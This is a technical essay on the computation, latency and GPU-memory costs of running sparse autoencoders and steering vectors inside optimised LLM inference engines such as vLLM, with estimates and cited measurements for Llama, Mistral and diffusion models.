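A fixed addition can require no extra computation if the model already adds a constant at the same point. The last matrix in each of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks has a bias, and the result goes straight into the residual stream, so adding the steering vector to that bias has the same effect as adding it after the layer. Llama 3 has no biases there, so an engine would have to add one. This requires the d additions again, although the engine can usually combine them with the preceding matrix multiplication. With either model, the edit applies to every token of every request until someone changes the weights again.

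It is also possible to fold in an edit that depends on the activation, provided the dependence is linear. Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, builds edits of the form "if concept P is present, behave like Q". Let p be a direction that detects P, q a vector that steers towards Q, and h the input to W, the matrix that writes attention's output into the residual stream. One version adds q whenever p · h exceeds a threshold. Another drops the threshold and adds (p · h)q, so the edit merges into the existing matrix:

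Wh + q(p · h) = (W + qpᵀ)h

The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the model runs the same number of operations. But the edit has no threshold, so it changes every token a little, and it pushes away from Q where p · h is negative. Kalajdzievski relies on the model being robust to these small disturbances.

In tests on Mistral 7B, dropping the threshold did not appear to hurt performance. On adversarial prompts that ask for harmful or toxic content, accuracy was 94.8% with the merged edit, 85.0% with the threshold and 61.7% for the unmodified model. The merged edit also scored slightly higher on a hallucination benchmark and on unanswerable questions. Scores for general chat quality stayed between 7.25 and 7.43, compared with 7.30 for the unmodified model.

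These directions came from differences in average activations on 100 example prompts per task, not from an SAE. An SAE latent that reads the residual stream is harder to merge, because the residual connection carries x past each layer without multiplying it by a matrix. The latent's threshold, or ReLU's cut-off at zero, can't be merged into a matrix at all.

### An extra layer instead of new engine code

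Computing only the selected latents has already worked in an applied project. *Sieve*, a December 2024 case study by Tilde Research and Adam Karvonen, describes a problem at Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. The model kept using regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in the tests when it was not supposed to. The team used SAE latents to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. In *Sam Marks's Shortform* on the Alignment Forum, Marks called this the first known application of SAEs to a problem that arose in practice, if the results held up.

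According to a reply in the thread, the team's code used a hook, a function that runs when the model reaches a chosen layer. The hook computed the values of the specified latents without running the rest of the dictionary, then shifted the activation along those latents' decoder directions by a corresponding amount. It was attached to a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which serves models much more slowly than an engine like vLLM, and Benchify had not put the system into production.

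Another commenter proposed running such an edit in vLLM, without changing the engine, by inserting a mostly empty transformer layer into the model. The layer's attention weights would be set so that attention adds nothing, and one neuron in its feed-forward block would carry out the edit. vLLM would load the result as a Llama model with one more layer than usual.

Parts of this would work in Llama. Setting the attention's output matrix to zero removes the attention's contribution. The feed-forward block uses SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplying SiLU's input by a large number K and dividing its output by K brings it within 0.28/K of ReLU. But each neuron also multiplies this result by a second linear function of the input, which would have to equal 1 on every token. That constant and the latent's own bias both require bias terms, which Llama's feed-forward blocks lack,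 so the operator would at least have to change the layer's definition.

Normalisation is a more basic obstacle, because Llama rescales the activation to a standard size before the feed-forward block. The block therefore gives the same output for x and 2x. But a ReLU latent with no bias is twice as large on 2x as on x, so a clamp must subtract twice as much. No choice of weights can reproduce this exactly. An approximation might be good enough at a layer where activations have similar lengths on most tokens, but it would fail on the very large first-token activations found in many models.

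A conditional edit that adds a fixed vector fits the inserted layer better. Rescaling doesn't change whether w_i · x is positive, and two neurons with biases can approximate a switch that adds the vector when w_i · x is positive. If the switch needs a nonzero threshold, the effective threshold varies with the activation's length.

Adding k layers to a model with n layers slows it by a factor of about (n + k)/n, which is 1.0125 for one extra layer in Llama 3.3 70B. The commenter, who expected the extra layer to be "horribly inefficient", gave the factor as n + kn. The slowdown is small, but the extra layer is still wasteful for such a small edit. A standard layer of this model has about 0.86 billion weights, and an engine would fetch and multiply them all even if nearly every one were zero. This is more arithmetic than Goodfire's full encoder needs, and about 52,000 times as much as clamping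 one latent directly. The engine would also reserve KV cache space for the new layer's unused attention. An operator who can modify the engine would do better to add the small calculation at an existing layer, as Kalajdzievski's thresholded version does.

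## Time added to each token

The slowdown from running a whole dictionary depends mainly on how many weights the dictionary has relative to the model. For Goodfire's dictionaries, this ratio is about 1.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages are reasonable estimates of the slowdown on a single GPU with efficient code. With several GPUs or research code, the slowdown can be several times larger.

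### Prefill

The model and the SAE both need about two floating-point operations per weight for each token. During prefill of a long prompt, when arithmetic limits the speed, the slowdown is therefore about

SAE weights used per token / model weights used per token

The table applies this to Goodfire's two dictionaries.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's operations per token | 16 billion | 141 billion |
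| Encoder only | +3.3% | +0.8% |
| Encoder and full decoder | +6.7% | +1.5% |
| Encoder and two full decoder passes | +10.0% | +2.3% |

The last row is for code that decodes twice, once to find the reconstruction error and again after the edit. Code that encodes everything and then changes a few decoder columns has an overhead close to that in the encoder-only row.

*PAPI* (2025) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 GPU as 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 103 milliseconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, and a full pass through the SAE adds about 7 milliseconds. A user wouldn't notice the longer wait for the first token, but the operator loses about 6% of the server's prefill capacity. These estimates exclude the attention computation, which grows with prompt length, so the SAE's share is somewhat smaller for very long prompts.

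An SAE takes a larger share of prefill computation in a mixture-of-experts model, because the model uses only some of its weights on each token. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion weights but uses about 13 billion per token. A 65,536-latent SAE on its 4,096-entry residual stream would add about 4% to the arithmetic, though it has about 1% as many weights as the whole model.

### Decode

During decode, memory bandwidth is usually the limit instead. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the minimum time for one step as

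t = (W + K) / B

where W is the size of the model's weights, K is the size of the KV cache that the step reads, and B is the GPU's peak memory bandwidth. An SAE with S bytes of weights adds S/B. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16.06 GB at 16 bits, so an H100, which can read 3,350 GB per second, needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to fetch them. Goodfire's dictionary for this model takes up 1.07 GB at 16 bits and adds 0.32 milliseconds. That is 6.7% again, because the model and the SAE both use two bytes per weight.

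The dictionary's share of memory reads changes if the dictionary and the model use different precisions. Many operators serve models at 8 bits per weight, which shrinks Llama 3.3 70B to about 71 GB. If an engineer loads Goodfire's 32-bit dictionary file for that model without converting it, the file adds 4.3 GB to each step's reads, or about 6%, compared with 1.5% when the precisions match.

Long conversations and large batches reduce the SAE's share because they increase K. With 64 requests of 2,000 tokens each, the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B is about 16.8 GB, slightly more than the weights. The dictionary still takes 0.32 milliseconds, but the minimum step is about twice as long, so the slowdown falls to about 3.3%.

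Batching also increases the arithmetic done for each byte of weights fetched from memory. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a 16-bit weight matrix needs M operations per byte of weights when a step has M tokens. An A100 can do about 160 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit for these matrices at around 160 tokens per step. This applies to both the SAE's matrices and the model's, so the estimate for a dense model stays about the same above and below that number of tokens.

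Sparse decoding can remove almost half of the SAE's memory reads. With 91 latents active, one token needs only 91 columns of the 8B dictionary's 537 MB decoder, which is less than 1 MB. A batch of 64 requests needs at most 5,824 columns, or 48 MB, even if every request activates different latents. The encoder is harder to shrink. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that most earlier optimisation targeted the decoder and that every pass still needed the full encoder.

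Skipping part of the encoder doesn't necessarily save time either. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) reports that a dictionary scoring only a sixteenth as many latents per token as its full counterpart still took 10–16% more accelerator time to train for ten million tokens. This may be because many small matrix multiplications use the hardware less efficiently than one large one. Custom GPU code might turn the smaller operation count into a speedup, but nobody had yet written it for this design.

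### Real decode steps are slower than the minimum

Chen measured decode for single requests on four types of GPU and found that fast GPUs use far less than their peak bandwidth. With a 2,048-token context, Llama 3.1 8B ran at 30% of the theoretical speed on an H100, or about 16 milliseconds per step. On an L4, a much cheaper GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, the model reached 78%. The H100 finishes each small operation so quickly that it often waits for the CPU to launch the next one.

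To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA graphs, which remove most of the launch delay without changing the operations. The time per step for Qwen 2.5 7B on the H100 fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. On the L4, the speedup was only about 3%.

The same SAE can therefore cause a smaller percentage slowdown in a slow engine than in a fast one. If the SAE adds 0.32 milliseconds to a 16-millisecond step, the slowdown is 2%, but it would be 6.7% if the model ran at its theoretical speed. An operator who speeds up the engine but not the SAE will see the percentage rise, even though each token arrives sooner.

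For small edits, launching the operation takes longer than doing the arithmetic. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) timed the same fixed edit done two ways, with the SAE's encoder and decoder and with a precomputed vector. The resulting activations differed by less than two parts in 100,000.

| Model | Latents | Full SAE, ms per token | Precomputed vector, ms per token |
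|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 0.92 | 0.071 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 2.04 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 2.22 | 0.076 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 131,000 | 2.04 | 0.077 |

An A100 could read both matrices of the Llama dictionary once in about 1.1 milliseconds at 16 bits, so the measured 2.22 milliseconds is plausible for code that uses 32-bit weights or reads a matrix more than once. The vector takes about the same time for every model, even though Llama's residual stream is almost twice as wide as Gemma 2 2B's. Nearly all of the vector's time is therefore fixed overhead.

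That overhead grows with the number of layers edited. Adding a vector separately at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would take about 2.4 milliseconds at this speed, slightly more than running the whole dictionary at one layer. Combining the addition with an operation the model already performs, or recording it in a CUDA graph, would avoid most of this overhead.

### Copying the dictionary to every GPU

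With tensor parallelism, adding GPUs reduces the share of the model's work that each one does. But if every GPU runs a complete copy of the SAE, the SAE's work on each one stays the same. The table shows the estimated slowdown for Goodfire's 70B dictionary, with everything at 16 bits.

| GPUs | Model weights on each GPU | Full copy of the SAE on each GPU | SAE split across GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
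| 1 | 141 GB | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 71 GB | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 35 GB | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 18 GB | 12.2% | 1.5% |

The same percentages apply to prefill, because each GPU does an eighth of the model's arithmetic but all of the SAE's. The overhead is larger when the SAE is stored at higher precision than the model. With an 8-bit model split across eight GPUs and a full copy of the SAE left in 32-bit on each, the SAE would add almost half as many bytes as the model.

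Putting a complete copy of the SAE on each GPU is simple, because each copy could start from the merged residual stream, which Goodfire used for Kimi K2 Thinking, without further communication between GPUs. Running the SAE on only one GPU would not save time if the model has to wait for the result, since the other GPUs would be idle until it finished.

Splitting the dictionary by latent avoids the repeated work. With eight GPUs, each would hold the encoder rows and decoder columns for 8,192 latents, compute those latents from the full residual stream, and decode any changes to them. The GPUs would then add their partial edits together, which takes one exchange of data between them. Llama 3.3 70B already needs two such exchanges in each of its 80 layers, so this increases the number of exchanges by less than 1%. A server that only reads features can skip the addition and have each GPU output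 its own active latents. TopK is harder to split this way because the GPUs have to compare their latents to find the k largest overall.

### More layers and wider dictionaries

The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of layers covered. Full passes through 65,536-latent dictionaries at five layers would add about 33% to the computation per token for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Following a concept through every layer would take more computation for the SAEs than for the model, because the dictionaries together would have more than twice as many weights as the 8B model and about 1.2 times as many as the 70B model.

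Width has the same effect. The percentages below are for both matrices at one layer on a single GPU.

| Latents | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 131,072 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 million | 107% | 24% |
| 16 million | 1,700% | 390% |

Sparse decoding would roughly halve these figures during decode. Removing latents that never fire could help more with the widest dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are live. Deleting the rest from both matrices would remove almost two-thirds of the weights without changing the output. The remaining dictionary would still be far too large to run on every token of an ordinary chat service.

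The time to clamp a few latents with a ReLU or fixed-threshold encoder needn't grow with the dictionary's width. The estimates above matter when a server monitors the whole dictionary, uses TopK, or runs code that computes every latent even to clamp a few.

### Measurements on a fully loaded server

In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) timed SAEs in a modified version of vLLM that still used CUDA graphs and continuous batching. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral 8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large on A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They split Mistral Large across eight GPUs and each of the other models across two.

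Each run sent 250 prompts without limiting the arrival rate, so the server always had as much work as it could handle. Prompts were 512 tokens long and answers 128 tokens. The team discarded the first three runs for each setup, averaged the next seven, and compared the results with those of unmodified vLLM.

| SAEs | Increase in mean inter-token latency |
|---|---|
| On one layer | 2.6–9.1% |
| On five layers | 13.5–42.8% |

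Running five SAEs reduced total tokens processed per second by up to 29.9%. These SAEs only read features, so steering would have added a little more computation.

The results are consistent with the simple estimates. Five times the one-layer range would be 13–45.5%, very close to what Blum and colleagues measured for five layers. They don't give the dictionaries' widths, so an exact comparison for each model isn't possible. But a complete 65,536-latent encoder on each of two GPUs should slow Llama 3.1 8B by about 6.7%, which is within the measured one-layer range.

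In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which hints at the widths. Five full 65,536-latent dictionaries would need 10.7 GB at 16 bits, leaving some room for working memory, but wider dictionaries with only their encoders loaded could also explain the figure. If each GPU did hold complete copies, splitting the SAEs between the GPUs could have reduced the slowdown considerably.

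Blum and colleagues attribute the lost throughput partly to the extra computation and partly to running fewer requests at once. The SAEs take memory from the KV cache, so fewer requests fit. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) notes that throughput depends heavily on how many requests a GPU can batch. In the 70B test, switching off the SAEs' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the KV cache raised it by a further 20%.

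Memory probably mattered less in the four-model test than in the 70B test, at least for the smaller models. The 70B test used prompts and answers of 6,000 tokens each, whereas 250 of the short requests in the four-model test would need only about 21 GB of KV cache in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over two 80 GB GPUs. The size of the largest slowdown also suggests that longer steps caused most of it. If each token takes 42.8% longer and the number of active requests stays the same, throughput falls by 30%, almost exactly the largest reported drop. However, the largest increase in time per token and the largest drop in throughput may come from different models, and Mixtral and Mistral Large left less memory free.

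A test at full load measures lost capacity, which determines how many GPUs an operator needs at peak times. It is much less informative about a half-empty server. That server can still handle every request, so the operator loses no throughput and users notice only the longer steps. The KV cache also has spare room, so the memory taken by the SAE may have no effect.

A fall in throughput also doesn't show which resource ran out. *SLIM* (2026) notes that several studies found reading the KV cache to be the main bottleneck at large batch sizes. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) warns that engineers often assume arithmetic is the limit when throughput stops rising with batch size. If an operator's users have conversations much longer than 640 tokens, the SAE's computation could cause a smaller slowdown and its memory use a larger one. The published percentages therefore can't replace a test with the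 operator's own traffic.

### Measurements on diffusion language models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) of Amazon Web Services timed SAE steering in discrete diffusion language models. These models start with text that is partly or fully masked or scrambled and refine all positions together over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. The researchers compared SAE steering with adding a plain steering vector, generating 20 samples per method, one at a time.

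The table divides their times per sample by the number of steps.

| Model | Steps | Unsteered step | Added by SAE | Total time with SAE | Total time with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD (124 million parameters) | 1,024 | 21.0 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.05× | 1.03× |
| DREAM (7 billion) | 256 | 29.4 ms | 3.5 ms | 1.12× | 1.00× |
| MDLM (124 million) | 1,024 | 25.1 ms | 4.3 ms | 1.17× | 1.00× |
| LLaDA (8 billion) | 64 | 13.0 ms | 6.6 ms | 1.51× | 0.97× |

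MDLM ran on an A10G, which is slower than the A100 used for the other three. One vector result is below 1, which suggests random variation of a few per cent between runs. SEDD's 5% slowdown with the SAE is barely larger than that.

Zhou and colleagues attribute LLaDA's large ratio to its short steps. If a step takes t milliseconds and the SAE adds s, the ratio is 1 + s/t, so the same s gives a larger ratio when t is small. If LLaDA's steps took as long as DREAM's, the extra 6.6 milliseconds would slow it by 22% instead of 51%. The number of steps doesn't directly affect the ratio, because the SAE adds the same time to every step.

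Short steps only partly explain this, because LLaDA's SAEs also added the most time per step. They covered four layers with 16,384 latents each, for a total of about 537 million weights. That is the same number as in Goodfire's 8B dictionary and equals 6.7% of the model's weight count, but the measured slowdown was over seven times that percentage. An A100 can read the SAE weights in only about half a millisecond at 16 bits, or one millisecond at 32 bits.

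The other five or six milliseconds probably came from the way the code ran the SAEs. Running them at 32 bits would make the arithmetic much slower on an A100, and each step processes every position in the text. Decoding twice to keep the reconstruction error would add time, as would running many small operations separately. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much time each of these added.

Fixed software overhead can add noticeable time even when the edit requires little computation. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compared three steering methods on a robot-control model that took about 127 milliseconds per call without steering. Their median times were within 1.2 milliseconds of each other, although one method multiplied the activation by a matrix and the others only added a vector. Most of the added time came from the PyTorch hook that interrupted the model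 to run the edit, so a simpler edit would not have saved measurable time. *Dr. No* (2026) measured one of the smallest slowdowns, 1%, from SAE steering in a vision-language model.

Tests with one request at a time can exaggerate the slowdown on a busy server, where all the requests in a batch share the time spent loading the autoencoder's dictionary and interrupting the model. This exaggeration matters more for ordinary chat models, because diffusion models already share the loaded weights among all positions of a text.

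Such tests can also understate an SAE's overhead in production. A slow research engine lengthens the unsteered step, so the time the SAE adds is a smaller percentage of it. More importantly, one short request uses little of the memory that a server would reserve for its KV cache, so the SAE can take several gigabytes of it without slowing the test. On a full server, that memory would have held the KV cache for other users' requests.

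## GPU memory taken from the KV cache

A loaded dictionary takes up GPU memory even when no request is using it. Engines such as vLLM give the KV cache whatever memory remains after everything else, so each gigabyte of dictionary shrinks the cache by a gigabyte. On a busy server with long conversations, the smaller cache can reduce throughput more than the dictionary's computation does.

### Size of the dictionary and its buffers

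The encoder and decoder each hold d × F weights, where d is the length of the residual stream and F is the number of latents. At b bytes per weight, the dictionary's size in bytes is

2 × d × F × b

The weights of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary take up 2 × 8,192 × 65,536 × 2 = 2,147,483,648 bytes at 16 bits, or about 2.1 GB. The biases add 0.15 MB.

The server also needs a buffer for the latent values, which takes F × b bytes for each token in a step. When 64 requests are each generating a token, the buffer takes 8.4 MB. During prefill, a chunk of 8,192 prompt tokens needs 1.07 GB, half as much as the dictionary.

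This buffer can shrink the KV cache even while the server is only decoding. *Elastic KV Cache for LLM Serving* (Sivashanmugam, 2026) explains that vLLM runs the largest batch it allows at startup, measures the peak memory and permanently reserves that much. If the SAE runs during this test, its prefill buffer can raise the peak. The reserve may grow by less than the full gigabyte, because the SAE can reuse memory that other layers need at other moments.

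Smaller prefill chunks reduce the buffer with little effect on latency. Sivashanmugam compared chunks of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the median time to first token differed by about 1%. With 65,536 latents, the smaller chunk would cut the buffer from 4.3 GB to 1.07 GB. Engineers also need to check the buffer's precision. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes a training experiment in which a few small 32-bit quantities, such as a bias, forced the software to store the whole array of latents at 32 bits. Fixing this cut peak memory from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB. Serving code that adds a 32-bit bias to 16-bit latents could double its buffer in the same way.

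### The same memory in tokens of context

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, calculate the cache for one token as two vectors per layer, times the length of each vector, times the bytes per number. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each stores keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, one token takes

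2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. Dividing 2,147,483,648 by 327,680 gives 6,554, so the dictionary displaces roughly 6,500 tokens of context. That is enough for about three conversations of 2,000 tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B needs only 131,072 bytes of KV cache per token, so its 1.07 GB dictionary displaces 8,192 tokens, more than the larger dictionary does. Throughput depends more on the percentage of the cache that the dictionary takes than on the number of tokens it displaces. Storing the cache at 8 bits, for example, doubles both the number of displaced tokens and the number that fit in the remaining memory.

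With tensor parallelism, storing a full copy of the dictionary on each GPU displaces more tokens from the KV cache. With four GPUs, each one stores two of the eight key-value heads, so a token takes 81,920 bytes per GPU and a 2.1 GB copy of the dictionary displaces about 26,000 tokens. With eight GPUs, it displaces about 52,000. If the GPUs split the dictionary instead, it displaces about 6,500 tokens regardless of the number of GPUs.

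### From lost cache to lost throughput

A request normally keeps its space in the cache until its answer is finished. If the cache holds C tokens and the average request occupies L of them, about C/L requests can run at once, so a smaller cache means smaller batches. Smaller batches make each step slightly faster, but not by enough to make up for running fewer requests at once.

A full cache also makes the GPU repeat work. Answer lengths aren't known in advance, so the engine can start more requests than it has room to finish. When space runs out, vLLM preempts some of them: it drops their cache and puts them on hold, and the user sees the answer pause. Once space is available again, it recomputes the dropped keys and values from the prompt and the tokens already generated. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide warns that frequent preemption can lengthen response times, and its suggested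 remedies include giving the cache more memory, whereas loading a dictionary leaves the cache with less.

Even on a lightly loaded server, a dictionary can make prefix caching less effective. Prefix caching stores the KV cache of common prompt beginnings for reuse, and with less spare memory, the engine has to discard these entries sooner.

### Five SAEs on a 70B model

In the ORIGAMI test on Llama 3.1 70B, Blum and colleagues first switched off the kernels (GPU programs) of five SAEs, which raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. They then returned the SAEs' 11.5 GB on each of the four GPUs to the cache, which raised the rate by a further 20%. The cache grew from 20,000 to 30,000 blocks, and the number of concurrent requests rose from about 35 to about 50.

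The number of concurrent requests rose as expected from the size of the cache. A vLLM block holds 16 tokens by default, so the cache grew from about 320,000 tokens to 480,000. Each request grows from 6,000 tokens to 12,000, averaging about 9,000, so the cache could hold about 36 requests before the increase and 53 after.

Completions rose much less than concurrency because larger batches take longer per step. In each decode step, every GPU reads about 35 GB of model weights plus its share of the cache for all running requests. That share is about 26 GB for 35 requests and 37 GB for 50, so a step with 50 requests requires reading 18% more data and produces 43% more tokens. If memory bandwidth limits speed, throughput rises by 21%, close to the measured 20%. This estimate leaves out prefill and recomputed requests.

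The measured percentages may be imprecise. Blum and colleagues mention 90 completed requests after the memory was returned to the cache. If that count covers only that stage, the two earlier stages completed about 75 and 67 requests, so the 12% gain is a difference of about eight requests.

By the same bandwidth estimate, one Goodfire dictionary would reduce throughput much less on this server. A full copy on each GPU would take about 5% of the cache and reduce throughput by 2% to 3%, not counting the dictionary's computation. Splitting the dictionary across the GPUs would lower the loss to less than 1%. But the loss could be far greater on two 80 GB GPUs, where the model's weights already take up 71 GB of each and only a few gigabytes are left for the cache.

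### Returning the memory while the server runs

CUDA graphs make it difficult to free an idle SAE's memory. A graph records the addresses of all the data it uses, so moving the dictionary or the cache would require recording a new graph. Blum and colleagues avoid this by keeping the addresses fixed and changing the physical memory behind them. Ordinary GPU allocation reserves addresses and memory together, but newer CUDA functions can reserve them separately, as *vAttention* (2024) explains. Addresses are so plentiful that *vAttention* can reserve 12 TB of addresses for one model's cache.

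The process for switching an SAE off is as follows:

1. At startup, the engine reserves a range of addresses for each layer's cache but puts memory behind only the first part. The rest of the range, called the tail, stays empty.
2. When the operator switches the SAE off, the engine disables its kernels in the recorded graphs between two steps.
3. The engine copies the SAE's data to CPU memory and detaches the GPU memory from the SAE's addresses.
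4. It attaches that GPU memory to the cache tails, in equal parts, because every block needs space in every layer. With 80 layers, 11.5 GB provides about 144 MB per layer.
5. It adds the new blocks to the list of free ones, and new requests can start using them.

Before switching the SAE back on, the engine must empty the tails. It preempts the youngest requests first, because they usually have the least work to redo, and continues until it has freed enough memory. It then moves the remaining requests' cache blocks into the smaller space, reattaches the freed memory to the SAE's original addresses, and copies the data back from the CPU. In the experiment, this interrupted 15 requests, consistent with the drop from about 50 concurrent requests to about 35, while a naive method would have interrupted all of them.

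Blum and colleagues don't report how long the memory transfer takes, but Sivashanmugam timed a similar mechanism that temporarily adds vLLM's prefill reserve to the cache. Attaching 3 GiB across 28 layers took about 30 milliseconds, and detaching it took about 3 milliseconds. At that rate, attaching 11.5 GB would take about a tenth of a second. Copying the weights back from the CPU would probably take longer, around half a second at 25 GB per second. Since the weights never change, a server could keep a permanent copy in CPU memory instead of copying them out of the GPU each time.

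Sivashanmugam concluded that lending out the prefill reserve wasn't worthwhile, because smaller prefill chunks free more memory with almost no delay. This doesn't apply to SAEs, because smaller chunks don't reduce the memory that an SAE's weights occupy. However, remapping that memory only helps when the whole server can do without the SAE for a while. If one user in fifty always needs it, the memory never becomes available.

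### Shrinking the footprint

A smaller dictionary helps even when the SAE has to run all the time. The table shows how much of the 70B dictionary each GPU in a four-GPU server would have to hold.

| Kept on each GPU | Memory per GPU | Context displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary, 32 bits | 4.3 GB | 52,400 tokens |
| Whole dictionary, 16 bits | 2.1 GB | 26,200 tokens |
| Whole dictionary, 8 bits | 1.07 GB | 13,100 tokens |
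| Encoder only, 16 bits | 1.07 GB | 13,100 tokens |
| A quarter of the dictionary, 16 bits | 0.54 GB | 6,600 tokens |
| A quarter of the encoder, 16 bits | 0.27 GB | 3,300 tokens |
| 50 encoder rows and 50 decoder columns, 16 bits | 1.6 MB | 20 tokens |

Keeping only the needed rows and columns saves by far the most memory, if the operator knows in advance which latents to read or edit and the activation function lets software compute them separately. A monitoring service that must search the whole dictionary can still drop the decoder. When a service needs the entire dictionary, splitting it across GPUs is the best option.

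#### Keeping the decoder off the GPU

A service that lets users steer any feature can keep the decoder in CPU memory. When a user picks a feature, the server copies that feature's 16 KB decoder column to the GPU and uses it for the whole answer. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a research library that keeps its decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Its memory use stays close to that of the model alone, even though its dictionaries are often much larger than the model.

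This works badly if the required columns change with every token. Decoding all 121 active latents for 64 requests could require 7,744 columns per step, or about 127 MB. At 25 GB per second, the transfer would add 5 milliseconds to every step. After collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire warned that the quickest way to ruin throughput is to make the GPU wait for large transfers to or from the CPU.

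#### Lower precision and smaller encoders

Converting Goodfire's 32-bit file to 16 bits halves its size and appears safe on the available evidence. chanind-goodfire trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B at different precisions. Using 16-bit weights changed scores on 113 classification tasks by no more than 0.001. Elsewhere in the study, low precision did the most damage on unusually large activations left out of training, but the 16-bit Gemma SAE's error on these was 0.99 times that of the 32-bit version. Doing the matrix multiplications at 8 bits also had little effect, with errors between 0.98 and 1.05 times the baseline.

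However, these SAEs used low precision during training, and nobody appears to have published a test of rounding a finished dictionary's weights to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding decoder columns to 8 bits should be fairly harmless. If a column's largest entry is about four times its typical one, the rounding errors would be about 1% of a typical entry and would barely change the column's direction. The effect of rounding the encoder is harder to predict, because a small error can push a latent across its threshold. An operator can test this offline by encoding the same text with the original and rounded weights and comparing the active latents.

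Setting some of an SAE's weights to zero saves little or no memory. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) zeroed 25% of the weights in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, after removing half of the weights in most of the model's matrices. Two measures of reconstruction quality typically fell by 2% to 5%. But an ordinary matrix stores zeros like any other number, so the SAE would take up just as much memory. A format that stored only the remaining weights, plus one bit per position to mark where they belong, would save 19% at 16 bits per weight, but the server would need special code to use it.

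The encoder design in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* saves memory without a special format. It produces the latents by combining the outputs of a smaller set of encoder rows in pairs. In one configuration, each group of 8 rows produces 16 latents, which halves the encoder and shrinks the dictionary by about a quarter. The paper reports that cutting encoder computation by more than 40% lowered explained variance by less than 1%. However, the operator would have to train a new SAE and label its features.

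#### Quantising the model instead

Lowering the precision of the model frees far more memory than shrinking the dictionary. Going from 16 to 8 bits saves about 70 GB for Llama 3.3 70B, more than thirty times the size of its 16-bit dictionary. However, an SAE trained on the original model may read features less accurately from the quantised one.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B but left its SAE unchanged. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values correlated above 0.9 with those from the original model on the same text.

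| Bits per model weight | Features that survived |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 81.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 4 | 12.4% |

The usual quality checks can miss this damage. At 7 bits, the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, improved by 5.6% even though almost a fifth of the features failed the test. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak value passed, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

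Duan used the simplest rounding method, and the more careful methods common in production may preserve more features. For now, using 8-bit weights looks like a reasonable way to free memory for an SAE. An operator with a 4-bit model should recheck every feature the service relies on or train a new SAE on the quantised model.

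## Steering inside an optimised inference engine

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B takes only 4,096 additions per token, but doing it with a research library can make each token take several times as long. Almost all of the delay comes from the way these libraries run the edit, as Python code in the middle of the forward pass. A fast engine can only run that code without CUDA graphs, and sometimes without batching. If a developer writes the same edit in a form that the engine can record, it slows the model by about 1%.

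### What a CUDA graph records

A forward pass is a sequence of kernels, and in eager execution the CPU launches each one separately. Suppose a 32-layer model uses ten kernels per layer and each launch takes 20 microseconds. The launches for one decode step then take 6.4 milliseconds, longer than the 4.8 milliseconds an H100 needs to fetch the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so the GPU spends part of the step waiting for the CPU. With a CUDA graph, the engine records the kernels and their arguments during one forward pass at startup, then replays them all with one command.

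According to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), array sizes and memory addresses must stay the same every time a CUDA graph is replayed, and ordinary Python doesn't run during replay. Engines handle changing batch sizes by recording graphs for many sizes and padding each batch to fit one. A batch of 50 requests might run in a graph for 64, with 14 unused rows. If no graph fits, vLLM runs the step eagerly, according to its design document, *CUDA Graphs*.

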